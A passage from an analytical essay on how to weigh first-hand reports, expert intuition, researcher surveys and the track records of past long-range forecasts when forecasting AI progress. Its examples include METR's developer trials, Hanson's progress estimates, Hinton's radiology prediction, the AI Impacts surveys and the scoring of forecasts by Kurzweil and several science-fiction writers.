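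The refusals are not necessarily better evidence than what the developers said, even though refusing meant turning down money. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the refusals. And as Domenic's experience shows, people can prefer working with AI even when it is slower, so a refusal to give it up is better evidence that they like it than that it saves them time.

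METR still seems likely to be right about the direction. The tools had improved, and the estimate for the returning developers had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. Neither the developers' accounts nor the damaged trial can establish how much faster they had become, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" on that point.

### What makes a report worth more

Forecasters often have no randomized trial to use, and in those cases first-hand reports deserve some weight. How much depends partly on how many people report and whether their mistakes are independent. If 16 developers independently misjudge the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points each, some too high and some too low, their errors mostly cancel out, and the typical error of their average is only about 10 points. But if they all overrate AI by 39 points for the same reason, perhaps because it makes work feel easier,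 their average is also 39 points too high, and asking 16,000 developers with the same bias would not reduce the error. It therefore helps to hear from people who use different tools, work for different employers and started with different expectations.

Records made at the time guard against faulty memory and selective editing. Sumner's report charts the project's commits hour by hour and its test runs, including failures, so readers don't have to rely on his memory of the 11 days. Domenic wrote a report as he finished each task, and when he reread them he noticed how much time the AI's missteps had taken. He was writing after METR had published its finding of a slowdown, so his account doesn't independently confirm it. A record of what happened still can't show what would have happened without AI. The most useful record for that is a prediction written down before the work starts. A programmer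 could also toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then compare the results after a few months.

A report also counts for more if it goes against the reporter's interest. Suppose an employee of an AI company would praise its tool 90% of the time if it helped him and 60% of the time if it didn't. His praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% belief that the tool helps to 60%. If he says it didn't help, the ratio is 4 in the other direction, and the belief falls from 50% to 20%. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, as he discloses in his first lines, so readers should discount his estimate of a year's work by three engineers more than his list of 19 faults. His critics can have interests too. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre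 results, but Kelley created Zig, the language Sumner had just abandoned.

How much a good report should change a forecast also depends on the forecast's resolution criterion. Suppose three people made forecasts in April 2026 for the end of the year. The first predicted that AI agents would translate at least one widely used program of half a million lines, the second that most such attempts would succeed, and the third that software companies would release twice as much software as in 2025. Sumner's report settles the first forecast. It should raise the probability of the second somewhat, depending on how many failures nobody has written about. It should hardly change the probability of the third, for which Demirer and colleagues' figure of 30% is a much better starting point.

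## When long experience in a field supports a forecast

Experience helped the developers in METR's first trial predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but it didn't keep them from misjudging how AI affected their speed. Developers get feedback on their sense of how long tasks take every time they finish one, but they never get any on their sense of AI's effect.

### What experience has to include

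The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained this kind of difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgement, and Klein for studying fire commanders whose quick decisions worked. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" treats intuition as recognition. A fire commander notices a cue he has seen before and remembers what usually follows. This works only if the environment is regular enough that the cues he can notice tend to come before particular outcomes. He also needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn which cues matter. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but practice improves their judgement because the odds stay the same.

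People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared the tasks of experts who had done well in studies, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with those of experts who had done badly, such as clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. The successful experts tended to have tasks that repeat, give feedback and break down into parts. They also mostly judged things, while the others had to predict what people would do.

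The same job can include both kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals often don't notice when they move from a question they have learned to answer to one they haven't, and that they can feel equally sure about both.

### Forecasting something nobody has seen

Forecasting a transformative technology has almost none of the features that help experts learn:

| | Will it rain tomorrow? | When will human-level AI arrive? |
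|---|---|---|
| Past cases to learn from | Hundreds a year | At most one |
| Wait for feedback | One day | Often decades |
| Do old cues still apply? | Mostly | Less so whenever the methods change |
| Does the answer depend on people? | No | Yes, on funders, lawmakers and customers |

The rain forecasters whom Brier scored in 1950 were poorly calibrated, even though they learned every day whether it had rained. They also needed feedback on how accurate their probabilities were.

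An AI researcher who runs 50 experiments a year for twenty years sees 1,000 results. If she says that a change to a model will probably work, her experience is a good reason to believe her. But she may not have seen any technology transform an economy in that time, so her experience gives much less support to a forecast of when one will.

Experts can also help cause the outcomes they predict, as in the typhoid problem. Suppose a respected researcher thinks an approach is hopeless and advises funders not to support it. The approach then makes little progress, and he becomes more confident that he was right.

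It helps to break a forecast into parts and ask which parts the expert has had a chance to learn about. An engineer who has worked on ten generations of chips may know a good deal about the eleventh, but she has no earlier cases to help her judge whether it will be enough for human-level AI.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

AI experts also disagree with one another far more than rain forecasters do. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If the field had reliable cues and all the experts had learned them, their answers should be closer together.

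The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson should do in this position. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence that she can use without becoming an expert herself:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
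4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

A layperson usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but she may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answer in return. Counting how many people agree with each expert can mislead her, because a thousand followers who believe whatever their leader says add no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion.

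Goldman is most hopeful about track records, because outsiders can often check a result even if they can't follow the reasoning that produced it. For example, people who can't calculate the date of a solar eclipse can still go outside on the predicted day and see whether it gets dark.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether AI systems might take over AI research and make progress explosively fast. Researchers at universities were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies. An outsider might want to settle this disagreement by appealing to the researchers' experience.

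The company researchers know more than the public because they can see systems that the public can't. Many also have a financial interest in forecasting rapid progress, since they will earn more if investors expect it. Academics may have other interests, such as wanting their research to remain relevant. Colleagues at one company see the same internal results and talk to each other every day, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

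Twenty of the 25 agreed that automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But people can agree that something would be dangerous and still disagree about when or whether it will happen. On timing, Goldman's first four kinds of evidence leave an outsider more or less undecided. Track records could help more, but she would need to know how dated predictions from both groups turned out, and interviews about an event that hasn't happened can't show that.

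### Asking experts how far they have come

Asking experts about the past, which they have at least seen, might avoid the problem. The economist Robin Hanson describes trying this in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference on probability and AI. He asked himself how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years, and guessed 5 to 10% of the distance. He then asked the same question of people who had been in their subfields for about that long, and kept adding answers until 2017.

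If a field covers 5% of the distance to its goal in 20 years, then at a constant rate it needs 20/0.05 = 400 years in total, so 380 remain. If it covers 10%, it needs 200 years in total, so 180 remain. Hanson first concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries", and later wrote of two to four centuries.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers in a table, and nine of the 14 entries that have a figure fall between 5 and 10%. The others vary enormously. Here are some of them, with the time left at a constant rate:

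| Expert and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
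| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson asked senior people about their own subfields, so their answers deserve more attention than an outsider's guess. He also sensibly guarded against a selection effect by asking about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a researcher could pick an area that had turned out well, call it a field and report great progress.

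But the precaution has a drawback, because people sometimes solve a problem with methods from outside the field that was working on it. Researchers in knowledge representation look for ways to write down facts so that a computer can reason with them. If a system learns to answer questions from ordinary text instead, somebody who sticks to the old definition may report that the field has made little progress.

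The sample is also small and informal, consisting of about 15 people Hanson met at conferences, workshops and private events. Nobody defined what 1% of the distance to human level is, so they weren't all measuring the same thing. The AI researcher Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years, and AI Impacts couldn't turn this into a percentage. The forecast is also very sensitive to the percentage. An expert probably can't tell whether AI has come 4% or 6% of the way to human-level analogy, but 4% implies 480 more years and 6% implies 313.

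Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain what went wrong here. Mitchell could know from experience what researchers had achieved since 1992. But to express that progress as a percentage, she also had to know the whole distance to human level, which nobody had travelled. She couldn't tell from experience whether researchers had covered 5% of it or half.

The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate. The people Hanson asked in 2012 reported no noticeable acceleration. But four later respondents, all between 2014 and 2016, reported some, and three of them said it had happened in the last few years, so he seems to have started asking just before the rate changed.

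### What 372 more years would involve

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that the median answer implies human-level AI 372 years after 2020, or 380 years after 2012. Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replied that this forecast can't be right because of what it would require.

The experts' twenty years of progress were also twenty years in which computers became vastly cheaper. If we assume that progress continues at the same rate because things carry on as before, the growth in computing power has to carry on too. Xu and Shulman worked out how much that would be:

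1. The cost of a calculation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, that makes about 48 tenfold falls, so each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much computing.
2. The world economy had been growing by about 3.5% a year. If spending on the largest AI system grows with it, spending rises by a factor of about 10⁵.
3. Together, these give about 10⁵³ times more computing power for a single system.

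Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations, so the system of 2392 would use about 10⁷⁶. As Xu acknowledges, the cheap computing in the first step would reach physical limits long before then.

Physical limits alone don't refute Hanson's forecast, because he could reply that growth will slow down and human-level AI will therefore take even longer than 372 years. The strongest objection is that evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation than 10⁷⁶ operations, so AI is very unlikely to need that much.

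This argument may involve a selection effect, because we could only discuss it on a planet where evolution succeeded, perhaps through extraordinary luck. Xu and Shulman doubt that this effect hides much extra difficulty, partly because similar abilities evolved more than once in separate lines of animals.

They conclude that the experts' percentages don't rise in a straight line. Suppose you have $1,000 that grows by 10% a year, and you want a million. You reach $100,000 after about 48 years. The rest takes only about 24 more, but you would expect it to take over 400 if you assumed you'd keep gaining the same average number of dollars each year. An expert who says "5% of the way" may be describing something like the amount of money, while the growth in computing power works more like the interest.

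Chimpanzees are some evidence for this. People would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared more than 99% of the way through evolutionary history, and human brains are only a few times larger than theirs.

The best objection to Xu and Shulman's argument is that more computing power may not help if nobody has the right ideas. If progress depends on ideas, and ideas come at a steady rate, a straight-line forecast might be reasonable. Hanson can't easily use this objection, because he has suggested elsewhere that better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms. Xu and Shulman's argument is weaker against people who don't hold that view.

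Even if the reply succeeds, it gives a strong reason to drop the 372-year figure but doesn't provide a date. How quickly the last 90% follows the first 10% depends on the shape of the curve, which we can't learn from the experts' answers.

### Newcomers and veterans

In 2016 AI Impacts included a similar question in a larger survey of machine-learning researchers. It asked how far their area had come since they started working in it, and the same arithmetic gave very different results:

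| Who answered | People | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Experience alone may not be a good reason to prefer the veterans' figure of 142 years. That figure comes from eight people, and veterans can differ from newcomers without knowing better.

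Suppose a field covered 2% of the distance to human level between 1996 and 2006, and another 10% between 2006 and 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 correctly reports 12% progress in twenty years. At that rate, the remaining distance would take another 147 years. A researcher who started in 2006 correctly reports that the field has covered about 10% of the distance that remained when she arrived. At that rate, it would take another 88 years. The two agree on every fact about the field, and the researcher who started earlier gives a longer forecast only because she averages a slow decade with a fast one.

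The newcomer's forecast is better if the newer rate of progress continues, but the veteran's may be better if the fast decade was a lucky burst. AI Impacts mentions both possibilities, and also that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Of all participants in the 2016 survey, 67% thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, which favours the first possibility.

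Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. People who named all of machine learning as their area implied that it would reach human level in 32 more years, while people who named a narrow part of it implied 44. One would expect the parts to reach that level no later than the whole.

When Grace and colleagues asked the question again in 2023, the median projection was 19 years. So the same simple method has produced forecasts of 19, 36 and 372 years, depending on who answered and when.

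### What happened in the subfields

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Commercial chatbots can now describe videos and photographs in fluent paragraphs, though they still make mistakes.

Cardie's figure of 20% for language implied human-level performance in about 2093. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of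 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

These results don't measure progress on Cardie's scale. The researchers chose tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, and success in the 2030 projection means work of minimally sufficient quality. But the results make it difficult to believe that the field still has most of a century to go.

Reasoning by analogy is a less clear case. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy tests. Mitchell, who had given Hanson the 5% estimate, then worked with Martha Lewis to test such models on unfamiliar versions of the problems, including some with a shuffled alphabet. The models did much worse on these versions, while people did about as well as before. Those models are old now, and the dispute was about how general their ability was.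 Still, researchers were comparing programs with students after about ten years, in a field that was supposed to need another 380.

Robotic grasping seems to have progressed more slowly than language, as Dollar's figure of under 1% would suggest. So the experts may have had a reasonable sense of which problems were harder, even though Hanson's arithmetic produced dates that were far too late for language. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's account, because researchers see every year which problems they are making progress on. But a few subfields aren't enough to establish that experts have this sense.

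### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton was too optimistic about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He was one of its main inventors and had believed in it for decades when many colleagues didn't. At a conference in Toronto he said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

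Ten years have passed since Hinton gave his advice in 2016. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when he spoke. Deena Mousa (2025), in the magazine *Works in Progress*, found that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48% since 2015, to $520,000.

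Hinton's remark contains at least two forecasts. One is about how well a program will read scans, which he was as well placed as anyone to judge. He was partly right, since programs have matched or beaten radiologists at spotting particular conditions in many studies, but they often do worse on scans from hospitals that weren't in their training data.

The other forecast is about what hospitals will do with such programs, and Hinton's experience gave him little help with that. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Hospitals also have to deal with regulators, insurers and the question of who is responsible for a missed tumour. And if reading a scan becomes quicker and cheaper, doctors may order more scans, which can create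 work for radiologists.

Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The clarification is reasonable, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on what would happen to the job as a whole.

A listener in 2016 could have separated the two parts. Suppose she accepted Hinton's confidence about the method and put an 80% chance on programs reading most scans better than radiologists by 2026. She might then have asked people who run hospitals how likely they would be to stop hiring radiologists within that time if such programs existed. If they said 10%, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Raising Hinton's part from 80% to certainty would only have raised the result to 10%. (The percentages are invented.)

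Radiologists know their job, but they have an interest in its survival and no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve, so they aren't the right people to ask about everything. The radiology case also doesn't show that AI researchers always expect too much progress, since the researchers Hanson asked seem to have expected too little progress on language.

### What large surveys add

A survey of thousands of researchers doesn't rely on a single expert such as Hinton or on 15 acquaintances. But the respondents still lack the relevant experience, and their answers show this in several ways.

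AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
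| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the edition AI Impacts published in September 2026, with dates as Portfolio reports them. The date for every task has come nearer with each survey, but the gap between the questions' dates is still larger than any change in that date between surveys.

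Nobody has fully explained the gap, though the questions differ in more than one word. Respondents reached the question about every occupation after forecasting the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

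In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up when asked. A person who has spent years helping robot arms assemble cars may never have thought about when machines will do everything, so small changes in wording can have large effects. In a smaller example he gives from 2016, researchers asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of doing a certain image-recognition task said 2020, while others asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%.

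Two other findings fit his explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. And in the first three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. Where researchers studied as undergraduates shouldn't affect their forecasts if they are all relying on the same technical evidence.

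Forecasters can handle the wording problem by combining the answers to both questions and reporting a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and reports a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is wide, but a single year would hide how much the answers to the two questions differ.

Who replied also matters. For the newest edition of its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 answers, of which it used 1,580. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey invites people who publish at academic venues and these companies now publish less. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as Field and colleagues' interviews suggest, including more of them would probably produce earlier dates. The answers were more than 18 months old when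 they came out. AI Impacts itself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

The surveys also ask about nearer, more specific milestones, such as when AI will write a good high-school history essay, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Alexander did so in 2023, relying on his own and others' judgement of when AI had reached each milestone. The 2016 forecasts looked very good. Respondents had been too early about as often as too late, and they had picked the right year for the essay.

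The 2022 forecasts, which used the same questions, looked very inaccurate. Nine of the milestones came earlier than respondents expected and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. Seeing finished tasks on the list may have confused respondents, but they did no better on five others, which they expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT achieved those five about three months after the survey closed.

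Alexander explains this by saying that people tend to choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the date. Someone who says "seven years" in 2016 about something that happens in 2023 looks prescient, but looks foolish for saying it again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted year for the median milestone moved later by three years. It would have stayed roughly the same if the researchers had known how fast things were moving, and moved later by six years if they had only had a feeling for how far off a hard problem should sound.

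Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, so hardly anyone had a chance to learn from the first round. The organisers could give respondents the feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe by inviting the same people each time and showing them their old answers next to what happened. That would probably help with milestones a few years away, but a researcher who says 2098 would have to wait decades for feedback.

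## How to score old long-range forecasts

People have published long-range forecasts for generations, and many of the target dates have passed. Scoring those forecasts fairly can give today's forecasters some of the feedback they lack.

### Five steps and a baseline

A fair score takes five steps:

1. Collect every forecast that fits a rule fixed in advance, such as "all statements in this book about the year 2000". This avoids the selection effect in lists of famous hits and blunders.
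2. Rewrite each forecast as a claim with a date and a resolution criterion, before looking up what happened. If the wording allows two readings, write down both. Report how many forecasts were too vague to judge.
3. Give the claims to several judges without the author's name, ideally mixed with other people's forecasts. Judges who admire or dislike the author then can't let that affect their verdicts.
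4. Have someone rate how surprising each claim would have seemed when the author made it. This is separate from whether it came true, and the raters should rely on documents from the time, because things that have happened tend to look obvious afterwards.
5. Score a baseline forecast on the same claims and compare.

A forecasting record can look impressive until it is compared with a baseline. Suppose that in 1990 a forecaster predicted whether each of 100 products would be cheaper or more expensive ten years later, after inflation, and got 70 right. If 70 of the products became cheaper, someone who predicted "cheaper" for every product would also have got 70 right. The forecaster's record shows no skill, because a rule that takes no knowledge to apply would have done as well.

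It can be hard to spot that a forecaster has done no better than a simple rule, because his answers may look very different from the rule's. Suppose the rule is to answer "cheaper" for all 100 products. The forecaster answers "more expensive" for 20 of them and is right about 10, so the rule is right about the other 10. He answers "cheaper" for the remaining 80, as the rule does, and is right about 60. Both get 70 right in total.

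His answers were still slightly informative, since half of the products he called "dearer" became dearer, compared with 30% of all the products. Someone who knew this and turned his answers into probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.20. Someone who ignored his answers and gave every product a 70% chance of becoming cheaper would score 0.21, which is nearly as good.

A forecaster can be far more skilled than someone with a much higher hit rate. If 40% of her forecasts of new inventions came true, and only 10% of comparable forecasts by her contemporaries did, she probably knew something they didn't.

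### Why past exercises teach so little

Hardly any studies of old forecasts include all five steps. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts. He found a few studies and commissioned another, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

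The most obvious problem is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

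Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially, and one covered only people 15 and older. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the real figure was about 370. The forecaster didn't give a margin of error, so a scorer has to decide whether that is close enough.

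Few old forecasts include probabilities, so their calibration is hard to check. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Old forecasts also usually lack a baseline, so a list of easy forecasts can be mistaken for a good record. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Some questions have a natural baseline. If you ask whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser will be right a third of the time. But "There will be high-IQ machines in 2000" has no fixed set of alternatives, so nobody can say how often a guesser would be right.

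The forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. Few exercises had several people or methods compete on the same questions, which also makes it difficult to learn which methods work.

Even a well-designed study might not apply to the forecasts you care about. Researchers who run tournaments choose their questions carefully, while Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly as part of a grant form, often about things with no clear base rate. But many of the staff had practised calibration, which older forecasters probably hadn't, so it isn't obvious which group should do better.

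### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how Richard Albright tested the list in 2002.

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good prediction that had come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant "Oops", and a 5 meant "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

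The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright's scale combines a forecast's accuracy with its impressiveness, which should be scored separately. The difference between a 1 and a 2 is how impressive a correct forecast was, while the difference between a 2 and a 3 is whether it was correct. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is 2, so the forecast counts as accurate even though half of the judges think what it predicted hasn't happened.

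We also can't easily tell whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 which of the 100 innovations they expected. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If that means they gave each forecast about a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, such as that most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser doubts this because the same book has a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the 100 main forecasts more likely than that. Even at 83%, their score would have been 0.39. Their hit rate could be respectable for such a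 bold list, but they were still much too confident in their forecasts.

### Three science-fiction writers

Kahn was famous for forecasting, and people may remember a forecaster because he got some big things right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this selection effect by choosing people who were famous for something else. He remembered that people talk about a "Big Three" of science fiction and looked up who they were: Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the law about elderly scientists. Karnofsky then asked Arb, a research firm, to score the predictions the three had made outside their fiction.

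Arb spent about eight weeks on the project. Its researchers gathered 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and found hundreds of predictions by searching for typical phrases and by reading. They and their contractors judged whether each had come true and rated its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. They published the data and offered to pay anyone who found a mistake.

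Karnofsky looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of them right, including some that were far from obvious. In 1964 he wrote that people in 2014 would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected transparent cubes that showed ballet in three dimensions. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein's hit rate was closer to 35%, and several of his correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would travel through time. One of his correct predictions was guaranteed because he made two that contradicted each other, that medicine would conquer the common cold and that we would probably still be looking for a cure.

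Leech (2022) sums up Arb's results in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* by saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He wanted to answer people who ignore forecasts about transformative AI because they think nobody can predict anything useful about the distant future. He argues that a good share of these predictions came true even though they were casual remarks by entertainers, so people who work hard on a forecast might do better.

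He admits he has no numerical standard for "fine". The difficulty ratings help, but they are opinions too. Arb lowered one prediction's difficulty to 3 after he had drafted his article. He disagreed with the change because he found that prediction more impressive than any still rated 4.

One reader also questioned whether Karnofsky had avoided selection bias, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may be less likely to be remembered as classic authors. That seems possible, though Arb scored only the non-fiction, which contributed less to the writers' fame. Another reader pointed out that forecasts of transformative AI are far more dramatic than most of the predictions in the study. This is a more serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, because a 50% hit rate on moderately surprising claims doesn't imply a 50% chance that an extraordinary one is right.

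### What did Heinlein predict in 1949?

Deciding whether a prediction came true can take a lot of interpretation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later, but Arb marked the prediction as wrong.

A reader called simon objected to this in the comments on Karnofsky's article, because Heinlein was writing eight years before the first satellite and hadn't mentioned large numbers of travellers. Arb's data collector replied that the context made it clear Heinlein was predicting mass space travel, which hadn't arrived by 1999. Just before the prediction, a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, she will go to the Moon and like it. Simon then found the passage in his own copy and agreed that the context considerably favoured Arb's reading, though he thought Heinlein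 could still have argued that he meant any space travel.

Arb's data collector and Simon never agreed on how to read another line from 1949, in which Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D.", and would be yours when you paid for it. The data collector took "cash on delivery" to mean that ordinary people would buy tickets. Simon thought it meant that the technology would be ready as soon as somebody, perhaps a government, was willing to pay a great deal.

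Arb was too generous elsewhere. It marked as correct a forecast that one electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. Its data collector agreed that the verdict was wrong and changed it to "ambiguous", but simon would have called the forecast a complete miss.

Disagreements of this kind could easily account for the gap between Asimov and Heinlein. In a list of 40 forecasts, 35% is 14 hits and 50% is 20, so reading six of the lower scorer's misses more generously would make the two men equal. A scorer can reduce this problem by reporting two scores, one based on the strictest readings and one on the most generous. Heinlein's forecast about space travel would then count as a miss in the first score and a hit in the second, and readers could see how much the result depended on the choice of reading.

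### Ray Kurzweil's scores, from 86% to 7%

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Unlike most futurists, he gave dates, so several people have scored his predictions, with very different results.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, which puts 86% in the top two categories. High marks seem to be normal when futurists grade themselves. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines reports a similar review in which he rated 66% of his forecasts correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%.

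Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). They rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. For a separate group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Both groups found slightly more than a tenth of the statements impossible to decide.

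The two groups judged the same statements about a year that had already passed, but differed by 12 percentage points. Everyone in both groups knew that the predictions were Kurzweil's, so neither group was blind.

The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the technology hadn't arrived. Someone who treated the two as a single forecast would have given him no credit. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, he loses four points for one mistake.

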